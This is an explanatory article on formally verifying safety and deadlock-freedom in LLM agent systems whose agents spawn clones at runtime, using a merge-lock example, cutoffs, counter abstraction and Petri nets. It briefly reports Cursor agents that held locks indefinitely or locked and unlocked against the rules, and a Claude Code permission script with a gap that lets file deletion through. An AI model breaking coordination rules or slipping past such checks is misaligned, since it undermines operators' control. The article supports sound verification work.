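# Verifying safety and deadlock-freedom in AI systems whose agents can be cloned or added while they run

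## What is being verified when agents can create other agents?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that a system can never behave in some unwanted way. Engineers have long applied it to processors, network protocols and other systems in which many components run at the same time. Systems built from language-model agents need it too, because several agents act at once on shared files and services, and an error may appear only when their actions occur in a particular order. A newer complication is that an agent can often start other agents while it works, so whoever checks the system beforehand does not know how many agents it will contain.

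### Agents and how they multiply

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next action, then carries it out. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent as having a language model, a set of tools and a memory. Tools are functions that the program runs when the model's output calls for them, such as reading a file or sending an email. In practice, an agent also has standing instructions, which come first in the model's input, and permissions, which determine which tool calls run immediately and which need a person's approval.

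In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, one short file can define most of an agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents the format: a name, a description of when to use the agent, its instructions and, optionally, its tools, model and permission mode. Such a file is close to an *agent template* for verification, which is the set of rules that fix an agent's possible states and actions. All agents built from one template follow the same rules, and a new agent built from an existing template is a *clone*.

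In Claude Code, the model in a running agent creates another agent by calling a tool named Agent, for which it picks a template and writes a message describing the task. The new agent has its own context window (the text that the model can read when it chooses an action) and returns only its result to the creator. It normally does not see its creator's conversation, so it is roughly a *fresh clone*, which begins in the template's initial state. Claude Code also offers a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation so far, with the same instructions, tools and model. A fork is close to a *full copy*, an agent that begins in its parent's current state. Even fresh clones can start with different text, because a template with persistent memory passes on notes that earlier agents wrote. Whether such clones are still interchangeable is a separate problem.

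Since version 2.1.172 of Claude Code, a created agent can create others, down to five levels below the main conversation. This limits the tree's depth but not its width. If every agent started ten others, the five levels would contain 111,110 agents. A template can also list the kinds of agent it may start, but Claude Code applies the list only to the agent at the top of the tree.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging*). The figure does not show how many of those agents touched the same files, or how many of them other agents had started. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, offers a clearer example of agents sharing work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of concurrent agents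 on a single project, which together wrote over a million lines of code. Willison's (2026) note of the same title summarises the arrangement Cursor ended up with, in which planners and sub-planners create tasks and workers carry them out.

### The merge lock

Agents that change the same code need a way to avoid interfering with each other. In an Anthropic experiment where Claude agents built a compiler, each agent locked a task before starting it by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version-control program that managed the shared copy, forced the second to choose another. The agent did its work, merged the other agents' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the lock file. A loop then started a new session. Cursor had less success with a shared file in which agents of equal rank recorded what they were working on. Agents held locks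 too long or never released them, and some tried to lock or unlock when the rules did not allow it.

The example from here on simplifies such arrangements to one coordinator, one lock and any number of workers. Unlike Anthropic's locks, which each cover a task, this lock covers merging. A worker is either idle or merging, and the lock is either free or taken. Three steps can occur.

| Step | When it can occur | What it changes |
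|---|---|---|
| start | at any time | the coordinator adds one idle worker |
| acquire | the lock is free and some worker is idle | that worker takes the lock and begins to merge |
| release | some worker is merging | that worker finishes, gives the lock back and becomes idle |

The property to prove is that two workers never merge at once.

Computer scientists have studied problems closely related to this example for decades under the name of mutual exclusion. In the version in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013), *n* trains share one tunnel. A train that needs the tunnel requests permission from a controller. The controller picks one of the requesting trains, and the others keep requesting until the tunnel is free again.

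### States, runs and ways to fail

A *state* is a complete snapshot of the system. In the example, it records which workers exist, which of them are merging and whether the lock is free. A *step* leads from one state to the next, and a *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and advances one step at a time. One possible run begins with no workers and takes the steps start, start, acquire (by the first worker), start, release and acquire (by the third). Ji and colleagues describe real agents in the same way. Their state contains every agent's context and the tool calls, messages and replies the agents have just produced. The results of those calls lead to the next state, and a round ends when no agent issues another call. However, their set of agents is given at the start, and no transition adds to it.

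Several steps are usually possible from the same state, so a system has many runs. A test executes some of them. *Model checking* automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property.

A *safety property* holds if the system never reaches a forbidden state. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the example of a financial planner made up of several agents, in which the transaction agent must not invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk. The paper contrasts safety with liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every user request. The difference matters for proofs because a finite run that ends in a forbidden state refutes a safety property, while a finite run without a reply doesn't refute liveness, since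 the reply may still come.

Systems can come to a standstill in different ways:

- A *global deadlock* is a state in which no agent can take any step.
- A *partial deadlock* is a state in which some agents can never proceed although others can.
- A *livelock* is a run in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

The merge-lock example can never reach a global deadlock, because the coordinator can always start another worker. It also has no partial deadlock as long as a merging worker can always release the lock. If a worker's session crashes while it holds the lock, all the other workers wait forever, as do the new ones the coordinator keeps adding. This is a partial deadlock. Even without a crash, the worker holding the lock may never release it, although it could, while the coordinator keeps starting workers. If progress is measured by merged code, that run is a livelock.

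Allegrini and colleagues use "deadlock" differently, to include a loop in which agent A delegates a task to agent B and B delegates it back, indefinitely. Both agents keep acting, so by the definitions above this loop is a livelock. It would be a deadlock if each agent did nothing until the other answered.

### Known, unknown and changing numbers

If the number of agents is known and each has finitely many states, model checking can in principle settle the question. For example, if seven workers are all present from the beginning, the start step can be dropped. With two states for each worker and two for the lock, there are 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible combinations. Only eight are reachable: one in which all workers are idle and the lock is free, and seven in which exactly one worker is merging and the lock is taken. A model checker visits these eight states and finds none with two workers merging.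 Less constrained systems can reach far more of their combinations, and because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, the search can become too large to complete even though it is possible in theory.

The second setting is a *parameterised system*, in which the number of agents, *n*, is unknown but stays fixed during each run. Each value of *n* gives a different finite system, and the property must hold in all of these infinitely many systems. The train model has this form. Its controller has a separate state and grant message for each train, so a designer who adds a train must also change the controller.

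In an *open system*, agents can join or leave during a run. "Start" is then an ordinary step, and the merge-lock example becomes a single system with infinitely many reachable states, since a run can always add one more worker. A search that visits these states one at a time never finishes. Jamroga and colleagues use "open" somewhat differently, for a system that agents can join or leave without changes to the design of the other agents. They measure openness by how much of the model one must transform to add or remove an agent. That transformation happens outside the run, whereas in an open system as defined here, the agents themselves bring about the change during the run.

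Neither a successful test nor an exhaustive check with seven agents shows by itself that the system works correctly with eight. Suppose the program behind the lock keeps a table with seven rows, one per worker, and records in each row whether that worker has the lock. An eighth worker is given the first row again, and its entry, "idle", overwrites the first worker's entry. If the first worker was merging at that moment, the table now shows the lock as free, so the program grants it again and two workers merge at once. With seven workers the overwriting never happens, so even a complete search finds no fault. For some systems, a separate proof can show that checking small sizes is enough for all larger ones, but no algorithm can decide the question for every system.

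The kind of clone matters as well as the number. In the example, "start" adds a fresh, idle clone. If a worker could copy itself in full while merging, the copy would begin in the merging state, and the safety property would fail with only two workers. This is a practical concern in Claude Code, where a fork made during a merge would inherit a conversation in which its parent has taken the lock. If a program enforces the lock by checking the caller's identity, the fork could not merge, but it might be able to if the lock is only a convention among the agents.

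### The language model as an unrestricted chooser

A proof concerns a model of the system, which here means a mathematical description such as the table of three steps. The language model inside each agent does not fit into such a description because it has far too many parameters and its answers to the same request can vary. Verifiers usually replace it with a component that may choose any permitted action, in any state and for any reason. Jamroga and colleagues treat their train controller similarly. It may grant the tunnel to any train that is asking, and an analysis has to allow for every choice.

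The resulting description is an *over-approximation*, meaning it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Any safety property proved for the description therefore holds for the real system too. For example, if no sequence of permitted choices leads to two workers merging at once, even a confused or manipulated language model cannot cause it. The proof also still holds when someone replaces the language model with a newer one.

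Whether the safety property holds then depends heavily on what "permitted" means. In Cursor's first design, the agents themselves updated the shared file. An accurate model of such a design must include improper changes to the file as possible steps, and the safety property then fails. The table's condition that a worker can acquire only a free lock describes a real system only if a program outside the language model rejects every attempt to acquire a lock that is already held and every merge without the lock.

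Claude Code has mechanisms of this sort. It can withhold a tool from an agent or run a script that inspects each command before execution. The script's exact behaviour matters. One script in Anthropic's documentation, written for an agent meant to run only read-only database queries, blocks commands that contain words such as INSERT or DELETE, but it would allow an ordinary shell command that removes a file. Other permission rules might still stop that command, but a model of the system that simply recorded the agent as "read-only" would omit a step that the script allows.

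The model can also be wrong about what counts as a single step. The table treats "acquire" as atomic, meaning indivisible. If a worker in the real system checks that the lock is free and then takes it in a separate step, two workers can both find it free and begin to merge. Course slides from UT Austin, which adapt Anthropic's experiment, therefore require only that the claim be atomic. They use the command that creates a directory, which succeeds for only one of two simultaneous callers.

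If the language model is represented as an unrestricted chooser, a model checker may report a violation that no actual language model would produce. Someone then has to add a restriction to the formal model and make sure that the real system enforces it. Progress is also harder to prove, because a component that may choose anything may choose never to release the lock. Any proof that every waiting worker eventually merges therefore needs a further assumption about what the language model will eventually do.

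## Can one proof cover every number of agents?

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is *undecidable*: no algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent template and every property, whether the property holds for every number of agents. Researchers have since looked for restricted kinds of system for which an algorithm does exist, and have built tools that return only correct answers but sometimes return none.

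### Why the general problem has no algorithm

*Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) sets out the usual proof, in which a group of agents imitates a *two-counter machine*, a program with a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or tests whether a counter is zero and jumps accordingly. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it halts.

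A system of *n* + 1 agents can simulate the first *n* steps of such a machine. One agent, the controller, tracks the current instruction. The other *n* store the counters, for instance with each agent holding one unit of the first counter, one unit of the second, or nothing. To add one to a counter, the controller makes an empty agent hold a unit of that counter. Both counters start at zero and each step adds at most one unit, so *n* agents can store the counters for *n* steps.

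One safety property is that the controller never reaches the halt instruction. If the machine halts after 1,000 steps, a system with 1,000 storing agents violates the property, although much smaller systems may not. If the machine never halts, the property holds at every size. An algorithm that could always decide whether the property holds at every size could also decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

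The theorem does not rule out a proof for one particular system, or an algorithm for a narrower class of systems. It also leaves room for a search for violations. If each agent has finitely many states, checking the system with one agent, then two, then three, and so on will eventually find any violation of a safety property, but the search never ends if there is none.

Much depends on what the agents can find out about each other. In the undecidability proofs, the controller has to know when a counter is zero, meaning that no agent is in a certain state, and the proofs for different kinds of system differ mainly in how they arrange this. When any two agents can interact, but only in pairs, the controller cannot be given this knowledge, and Bloem and colleagues report that algorithms exist for both safety and liveness properties. These algorithms count the agents in each state instead of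 following them individually. If one agent can instead send a message that reaches all the others at the same instant, safety is still decidable but liveness is not.

### A model in which agents join and leave

These results concern systems whose number of agents is unknown but fixed during a run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) lets that number change. Its model, the *open interpreted system*, has one agent template and one *environment*, which represents everything that is not an agent, such as a lock or a controller. The template fixes an agent's possible states, its initial state and the actions it may choose in each state. The agent's next state depends on its present state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the other agents perform. Because the set does not record how many agents performed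 each action, the next state is the same whether one other agent performed an action or fifty did.

A run starts with the environment alone. There are three kinds of step:

- All agents present and the environment act at the same time.
- A new agent joins in the template's initial state, with an identity number that no agent has had before in the run.
- One agent leaves.

Agents can join and leave at any moment. If a new agent should start work only under some condition, the template can make it wait in its initial state for a joint action with the rest of the system. Properties can use the identity numbers to follow one agent through a run. A joining agent corresponds to a fresh clone, and the model has no direct counterpart for a full copy.

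The paper's example is a version of the train tunnel in which the trains are agents and the controller is the environment.

| Component | State | Possible actions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | outside (initial) | wait, approach | *approach* leads to "entering" if the controller's action is *go* and the other trains all wait; otherwise the train stays outside |
| Train | entering | enter | the train is in the tunnel |
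| Train | in the tunnel | wait, exit | *exit* leads back outside |
| Controller | green (initial) | go | the light turns red when a train enters |
| Controller | red | stop | the light turns green when a train exits |

If the light is green and one train approaches while the others wait, that train moves to "entering" and enters the tunnel in the next step. The light is still green during that step, so a second train might try to approach, but its attempt fails because the first train's action is *enter*, not *wait*. If two trains approach together, neither advances.

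Taken literally, the rules also keep a lone train outside forever. With no other trains, the set of their actions is empty, which is not the same as a set containing only *wait*. A check with one train would therefore never cover the case where a train is in the tunnel, and would not detect any fault that occurs there.

### Why joining and leaving do not make the problem easier

Verification of open interpreted systems is also undecidable. This proof uses a *lossy* counter machine, whose counters can drop at any time without an instruction. The environment tracks the machine's current instruction, and each agent stores at most one unit of a counter. To add one to a counter, the environment acts jointly with an agent that stores nothing yet, or waits for one to join. When an agent that stores a unit leaves, the counter drops by one, which simulates the machine's spontaneous losses.

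Before the imitation begins, the environment adds any number of units to each counter and then jumps to any instruction, so the runs cover every possible starting point. The property to check is that the machine always reaches a halting instruction, wherever it started. No algorithm can decide this for lossy counter machines, so none can decide it for open systems either. Because this proof concerns a liveness property, it doesn't by itself show that checking for forbidden states is undecidable.

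### What the open model restricts

To obtain any procedure at all, Kouvaros and colleagues restrict both the systems and the properties:

- All agents come from one template. The results would survive an extension to finitely many templates.
- New agents always begin in the initial state.
- Only finitely many agents join in any one run, although there is no limit on how many.
- Properties may not refer to "the next step". With that operator, a property could count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013).
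- Properties must concern all runs and all agents. "Two trains are never in the tunnel together" is allowed, but "some run brings a train into the tunnel" is not.

The limit on joins doesn't affect safety properties, because a run reaches a forbidden state after finitely many steps and so after finitely many joins. It does affect progress properties, because the model leaves out the livelock in which a worker keeps the merge lock while the coordinator goes on starting workers forever, although it keeps similar runs in which the coordinator eventually stops. Kouvaros and colleagues defend the limit on the grounds that a physical system never contains more drones or bidders than somebody has built. This argument is less convincing for software agents, because a service can keep starting them for as long as it runs. Kouvaros and colleagues also think that any decidability result for open systems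 will probably need such a limit. They find a corresponding restriction in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), an earlier work that reduces some open systems to equivalent finite ones.

In return, the limit lets the verifier turn an open system into one of fixed size by adding two states to the template, "not yet joined" and "departed". All *n* agents then exist from the start, but each does nothing before its *join* action or after its *leave* action. For the two classes of system the paper studies, the open system has a property exactly when the rewritten system has it for every *n*. The proof matches runs of the two systems. If, say, 40 agents join during an open run that violates the property, the rewritten system with 40 agents can reproduce that run. Conversely, every run of the rewritten system corresponds to an open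 one.

For the merge lock, the rewriting gives each worker three states: not started, idle and merging. The coordinator's start step becomes a worker's move from "not started" to "idle". Methods for an unknown but fixed number of agents can then cover workers that appear during the run.

### How a small system can stand for all larger ones

The most direct of these methods is to find a *cutoff*, a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size settles the property for all sizes. Proving that a cutoff exists requires relating the runs of a small system to those of every larger one. A system *simulates* another if, for each run of the other, it has a run that is the same as far as the property is concerned. If a small system simulates a larger one and the property holds in all runs of the small system, then it also holds in all runs of the larger one.

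Take the merge lock as an example, and suppose that a run with 100 workers ends at the first moment when two of them are merging at once. We can delete every step taken by the other 98. Until that last moment at most one worker was merging at a time, so whenever one of the two took the lock, nobody else was merging. The lock is therefore also free at the same point in the shortened run, which makes it a possible run with two workers. So a violation with 100 workers would imply a violation with two. But the system with two workers has only three reachable states once both have started (both idle, or either one merging), and none of them is a violation. The property therefore holds for any number of workers.

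The same deletion fails for the faulty program whose table had seven rows. Its eighth worker overwrites the first worker's entry only because six others started in between. Deleting those six gives the eighth worker its own row, so the fault disappears.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove a general result of this kind for systems in which agents act either alone or all together. The cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions, which for most published properties is one or two. First, since the agents all follow the same rules and start in the same state, a property that holds for agents 1 and 2 holds for every pair. It then remains to match runs in both directions:

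1. To get from a large system to a small one, delete the solo actions of the agents that the property doesn't mention. In this class an agent's solo action never affects another agent, so what remains is a run of the small system.
2. To get from a small system to a large one, let the extra agents copy agent 1. Whenever agent 1 acts alone, each of them performs the same action directly afterwards. When all agents next have to act together, the extra ones are in the same state as agent 1 and can take part.

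The first direction is enough to prove that a property holds at every size. The second ensures that a failure in the small system also occurs in the larger ones. A reference to "the next step" would cause problems in the second direction because the large system needs several steps to match one step of the small system.

The method was tested on robots that each move along their own track, with a sensor that can be wrong by one position. A robot halts when its sensor reads three or more. The property to be checked was that a robot that has halted knows that every other robot is in the goal region. An agent "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. The property refers to two robots, so the model checker MCMAS-P examined a system of two, with 201 states, in less than 0.1 seconds. The ordinary checker needed 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868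 seconds for 60, and with 90 it could not finish building the model within an hour.

The copying argument does not work for a lock, because while worker 1 is merging, the other workers can't copy it into the merging state. The 2014 workshop slides *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, add actions that one agent performs together with the environment, such as taking a lock. (Their "open" systems have an unknown but fixed number of agents.) The cutoff is then two, or the number of agents that the property mentions if that is larger. The main condition is that the environment never blocks an action that a lone agent would take next. The merge lock meets this condition because a lone worker always finds the lock free when it is idle and can always release it when merging. The cutoff for this property is therefore two, which agrees with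 the deletion argument.

Not every system has a cutoff. The slides include an example in which a small template and environment share two actions in a loop. A property can express how many times the loop occurs, and therefore how many agents there are, so checking a fixed number of agents is not enough to prove every property for all larger numbers.

### Cutoffs that depend on how agents communicate

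Agents can also take turns by passing a token around a ring, with only the holder allowed to act on the shared resource. Bloem and colleagues report that Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs between 2 and 5 for such rings. The exact cutoff depends on the property but not on the template, so an agent with thousands of states needs no larger ring than an agent with three. However, the token must carry no information, because the problem becomes undecidable if the token can hold different values, even when it travels in only one direction. These rings also stay the same size during a run, whereas inserting a clone would change which agents are neighbours.

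In *guarded protocols*, an agent can take a step only if either some other agent or all other agents are in states from a given set. For protocols with only "some other" conditions, Emerson and Kahlon proved a cutoff of |*Q*| + 2, where |*Q*| is the number of states in the template. For protocols with only "all other" conditions, the cutoff is 2|*Q*| + 1, provided that an agent can stay in its initial state indefinitely without blocking any other agent. Verification is undecidable for protocols that use both kinds of condition.

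The merge lock could be such a protocol, with the rule that a worker may start merging if all others are idle. With two states the cutoff would be 5, and with the extra state "not started" it would be 7. Both are more than the two workers needed before, but still easy to check. The rule assumes that a worker can inspect all the others and begin merging in one indivisible step. A real program would need some kind of lock to guarantee that.

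A cutoff of this kind is much less useful for a detailed template. If an agent has 1,000 states, a cutoff of |*Q*| + 2 requires checking systems of up to 1,002 agents, which have up to 1,000¹⁰⁰² combinations of states. A model of a language-model agent therefore has to leave out the text in the agent's context and include only a few states that matter for the property, such as whether the agent holds the lock.

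A coordinator with workers also resembles the systems in Emerson and Namjoshi's *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, which consist of one control process and any number of identical user processes, all moving in step. An algorithm can check a class of temporal properties for these systems, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems can take time exponential in the size of the system's description.

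### What MCMAS-OP can check

Kouvaros and colleagues found a complete algorithm for one class of open systems, which they call *collective*. In a collective system, an agent's next state may depend on which actions occur in a round, but not on whether another agent has chosen the same action. The verifier rewrites the system with the two additional states and applies an existing algorithm for robot swarms. Mutual-exclusion protocols fall outside this class. In the tunnel, for example, an approaching train must be able to detect whether another is approaching too. The complete algorithm therefore doesn't apply to the merge lock, at least not in this form.

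Their second class covers *interleaved* systems, in which only one action happens at a time. One agent performs it alone, one agent performs it with the environment, or all agents perform it with the environment. This class includes locks, but it is undecidable, so the procedure for it may end without an answer. It has two stages:

1. It rewrites the system and tries existing incomplete methods for an unknown but fixed number of agents.
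2. If these give no result, it looks for a cutoff of the original system, without joining and leaving. That cutoff carries over to the rewritten system if new agents enter at the right phase. A new agent must wait for an action that all agents perform together, which puts it in the same state as the others. The procedure then checks every size up to the cutoff.

Any answer it gives is correct. Workers that can take the lock as soon as they start do not meet the second stage's condition, so the result for them depends entirely on the first stage.

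A tool called MCMAS-OP implements both procedures and was tested on two examples, using a desktop processor and 16 GB of memory. In the collective example, any number of robots move along a track with four positions and should stop at position 2 or 3. The tool confirmed all three properties, including that a halted robot is always in the target region. The model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds and 199 MB to build.

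The interleaved example, the tunnel, had 45 reachable states, took 0.0023 seconds to build and used 31 MB of memory. MCMAS-OP confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together and that the light is red whenever a train is inside. The third property, that a red light always turns green again, failed because a train can leave the system while it is in the tunnel.

The tunnel result is close to what the merge lock needs, with "in the tunnel" in place of "merging". It shows that a proof for any number of joining agents can take little computation if the template is tiny. It is weak evidence about larger templates, since the paper tests only these two textbook problems and its authors knew of no other tool to compare with. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers the source code of MCMAS-P and MCMAS-OP and describes both as experimental.

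### Agents with neural networks or random behaviour

In all these models, a person writes the agent's rules. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) allows part of the template to be a trained neural network. The network assigns what the agent observes to a category, and ordinary program rules determine which actions that category permits.

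The method keeps as many individual agents as the property mentions and replaces all the others with a single abstract agent. This abstract agent records which states have at least one agent in them, but not how many. For a property that must hold in all runs, checking the abstract system and the concrete system that contains only the mentioned agents is enough to determine whether the property holds for every number of agents. The method can also find an *emergence threshold*, a number of agents at and above which the property holds.

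The example is a game in which a colony needs guards. An agent loses health when it guards and regains it when it rests, but if nobody guards, every agent loses health. The network had two hidden layers of four neurons each and was trained in a group of four. The first property checked was whether at least two agents can still be alive after a given number of steps in some course of events. For two steps, a colony of two was enough, while three, four or five steps required at least three agents. The second property was whether a given number of agents survive in every possible course of events. This failed after a single step, since the agents might all choose to rest.

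The extension covers only properties about a limited number of steps, because the problem is undecidable for unlimited runs even when the number of agents is known. The number of agents is also fixed during a run. Even with these restrictions, one check of the abstract system over five steps took 2,197 seconds, and checks over six steps exceeded the one-hour limit. The network has only eight hidden neurons, so it is far smaller than a language model. Assuming that the language model could choose any available action avoids this computation and gives proofs that hold for runs of any length, but those proofs cannot use anything the model has learned.

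Lomuscio and Pirovano add probabilities in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022). Their agents can come from several templates, and an action can lead to different states with given probabilities, so a property can concern how likely an outcome is. This verification problem is also undecidable, and they knew of no cutoff results for systems with random behaviour. They use an over-approximation that counts agents, and their procedure may end without an answer. They applied it to examples including robots searching for food and the jamming of a communication channel. The number of agents again stays the same throughout a run, and the template must state every probability as a number. For a language-model agent, someone would have to estimate those probabilities, and any proof would depend on the estimates.

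## How does counting agents replace tracking each one?

With seven workers, the merge lock has eight reachable states, and seven of them differ only in which worker is merging. The same things can happen next in all seven, apart from the workers' names. A model checker can therefore treat them as a single state, "one worker is merging and the lock is taken", which leaves two states whether there are seven workers or 700.

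A *counter abstraction* records how many of a system's agents are in each state, but not which ones. Checking a large system this way takes much less computation, and for safety properties the abstraction also leads to an algorithm that covers every number of agents at once. Both benefits depend on the agents being interchangeable.

### When it is safe to merge states

A *permutation* π reassigns the agents' names one to one. Applying π to a state *s* replaces each name in *s* with its new one, which gives the state π(*s*). For example, if π swaps workers 1 and 2, and worker 1 is merging in *s*, then worker 2 is merging in π(*s*). If the program also stores the name of the worker that has the lock, and that name is 1 in *s*, it is 2 in π(*s*).

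A permutation is a *symmetry* of the system if it meets two conditions:

- For every step from *s* to *t*, there is also a step from π(*s*) to π(*t*).
- It turns initial states into initial states.

Agents are interchangeable if every permutation is a symmetry.

In 1993, Clarke, Filkorn and Jha published a way to use symmetry when checking temporal properties, as did Emerson and Sistla in *Symmetry and Model Checking*. Emerson and Sistla prove that the runs of the merged system correspond to those of the original. Suppose the merged system has a step from group A to group B. Then some state *s* in A has a step to some state *t* in B. Any other state in A is π(*s*) for some symmetry π, so it has a step to π(*t*), which is also in B. Every state in A can therefore take a step into B. Repeating this argument turns any run of the merged system into a run of the original.

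The property being checked must also not distinguish between states that the model merges. "Two workers never merge at once" meets this condition because it names no worker. The merged model can't be used to check "Worker 3 never merges", because it no longer distinguishes worker 3 from worker 5. For that property, the verifier can be restricted to permutations that leave worker 3 in place, so that the model tracks worker 3 individually and counts the others.

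This makes progress properties harder to verify. They usually need *fairness* assumptions, such as that no agent stays ready to act forever without getting a turn. Such an assumption sets a separate condition for each agent, so a reduction that must preserve each condition individually cannot treat any agents as interchangeable. Emerson and Sistla (1994), in *Utilizing Symmetry when Model Checking under Fairness Assumptions*, report that the 1993 methods save nothing under standard fairness assumptions.

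Whether counts are enough also depends on how the agents are connected. Emerson and Sistla show that if all agents follow the same rules, the system has the same symmetries as the network that connects them. Ten agents that can all communicate with each other have 10! = 3,628,800 symmetries, while ten agents in a ring have only 20 (ten rotations, each with or without a reversal). Keeping only the counts would be wrong for a ring, because an agent's neighbours affect what it can do.

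Ip and Dill made symmetry easier to guarantee by introducing a data type for names, the *scalarset*, whose restrictions prevent a program from treating one name differently from another. *Exploiting Symmetry*, a page of instructions for the model checker SMV, gives the main restrictions. A program may not mention a particular name, and the only operation allowed on two names is testing whether they are equal. A lock that stores its holder's name and compares it with the caller's name follows these rules. The faulty program with a seven-row table breaks them by calculating a row from the worker's number. Workers 1 and 8 share a row but workers 1 and 2 do not, so swapping workers 2 and 8 changes what can happen, and a counter abstraction of the program would miss the fault.

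### How much counting saves

Suppose ten identical agents each have four possible states. Tracking each agent separately gives 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, while counting how many agents are in each state gives only 286. In general, *n* identical agents with ℓ states each have ℓⁿ combinations when tracked separately, but only (*n* + ℓ − 1)! / (*n*! (ℓ − 1)!) count vectors.

| Agents | Named states | Count vectors |
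|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 |
| 100 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |

For a fixed number of local states, the number of count vectors grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

Counting helps much less when each agent has many states. Appold (2010) notes in *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries for Symbolic Model Checking* that merging can reduce the number of states by at most a factor of the number of symmetries, which is *n*! for *n* interchangeable agents. Ten agents with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combinations when tracked individually, and counting still leaves about 2.9 × 10²³ count vectors. Counting, like cutoffs, therefore needs a template with few states.

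A model checker can also merge states without first building the full system. The method that Appold extends computes the next states of the original system and immediately replaces each with a standard representative. If agents are interchangeable, it can find the representative by sorting the list of their states, so "idle, merging, idle" and "merging, idle, idle" both become "idle, idle, merging". Appold saves further work by using symmetries within a single state. If 50 workers are idle, the checker tries the next step for only one of them because the other 49 would lead to the same representative.

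### Starting an agent adds a token

So far the number of agents has been fixed. If the coordinator can keep starting workers, the counts have no upper limit, so there are infinitely many possible count vectors. A *Petri net* describes such a system with a finite set of rules. It has *places*, which hold any number of identical tokens, and *transitions*, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A transition can occur whenever the tokens it removes are available.

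The merge lock needs three places: *free*, *idle* and *merging*. A token in *free* means the lock is available. Each token in *idle* or *merging* represents a worker.

| Transition | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | one *idle* token |
| acquire | one *free* token and one *idle* token | one *merging* token |
| release | one *merging* token | one *free* token and one *idle* token |

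The initial state has one *free* token and no workers. Starting a fresh clone adds a token to the place for the template's initial state. A full copy would instead add a token to the place its parent is in. When a worker leaves, a transition removes a token and adds none.

A transition in an ordinary Petri net can require tokens to be present but cannot require a place to be empty, so these nets cannot simulate the two-counter machines used to prove the undecidability results. The merge lock does not need to test that no worker is merging, because an idle worker takes the only *free* token and leaves none for the others.

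### Why a backward search finishes

*Coverability* is the question of whether the system can reach a state with at least a given number of agents in each of certain local states. Whether two workers can merge at once is a coverability question, because the answer is yes if the system can reach any state with at least two *merging* tokens, however many tokens are in the other places.

If a transition can occur in one state, it can also occur in any larger state, meaning one with the same tokens plus some extra ones, and the extra tokens remain afterwards. So if a state can lead to a violation, every larger state can too. The set of states that can lead to a violation is infinite, but a finite list of minimum requirements, such as "at least two *merging* tokens", describes it completely.

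The algorithm starts with the forbidden states and works backwards. For each requirement on its list and each transition, it calculates the fewest tokens that must be present before the transition for the requirement to hold afterwards. Suppose the requirement is *v* tokens in some place, and the transition removes *c* tokens from that place and adds *p*. Before the transition, the place must then contain at least

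max(*v* − *p*, 0) + *c*

tokens. The algorithm adds the new requirement to its list unless one already there covers it. A requirement of three *merging* tokens adds nothing to a requirement of two, for example.

The search always finishes because of Dickson's lemma, which states that in every infinite sequence of count vectors, some vector is at least as large in every place as an earlier one. The search adds a vector only if it is not at least as large in every place as any earlier one, so it cannot go on forever. When no new requirement appears, the list describes every state from which a violation is possible. The system is safe exactly when the initial state satisfies none of the requirements.

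### The merge lock, worked backwards

For the merge lock, the search begins with the requirement of two *merging* tokens.

| Requirement | Earlier requirement it comes from | What the search does with it |
|---|---|---|
| two *merging* | the forbidden states themselves | keeps it |
| one *free*, one *idle*, one *merging* | two *merging*, before *acquire* | replaces it with the next one |
| one *free*, one *merging* | the previous one, before *start* | keeps it |
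| two *free*, one *idle* | one *free* and one *merging*, before *acquire* | replaces it with the next one |
| two *free* | the previous one, before *start* | keeps it |

In two of the rows, the search drops the need for an idle worker because the coordinator can always start one. The other combinations of a requirement and a transition add nothing new to the list. For example, two *merging* tokens after a *release* require three before it, and two *free* tokens after it could have come from one *free* and one *merging*.

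The search therefore stops with three sets of states: two workers merging, one worker merging while the lock is free, and two free lock tokens. The initial state has one *free* token and no workers, so it is in none of these sets. This means two workers can never merge at once, no matter how many the coordinator starts.

The result also provides a proof that is easy to check by hand. Together, the three sets contain exactly the states with at least two *free* and *merging* tokens in total. The statement "this total is at most one" is an *inductive invariant*, meaning that it is true at the start and every possible step preserves it. *Start* changes neither count, *acquire* turns a *free* token into a *merging* one, and *release* does the reverse.

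If a worker can copy itself in full while merging, the same backward search finds the fault. The new transition removes one *merging* token and adds two, so two *merging* tokens could have come from one. That one could have come from a *free* token and an *idle* token, and those could have come from a *free* token alone. The initial state has a *free* token, so the system can reach the violation through the transitions start, acquire and copy, in that order.

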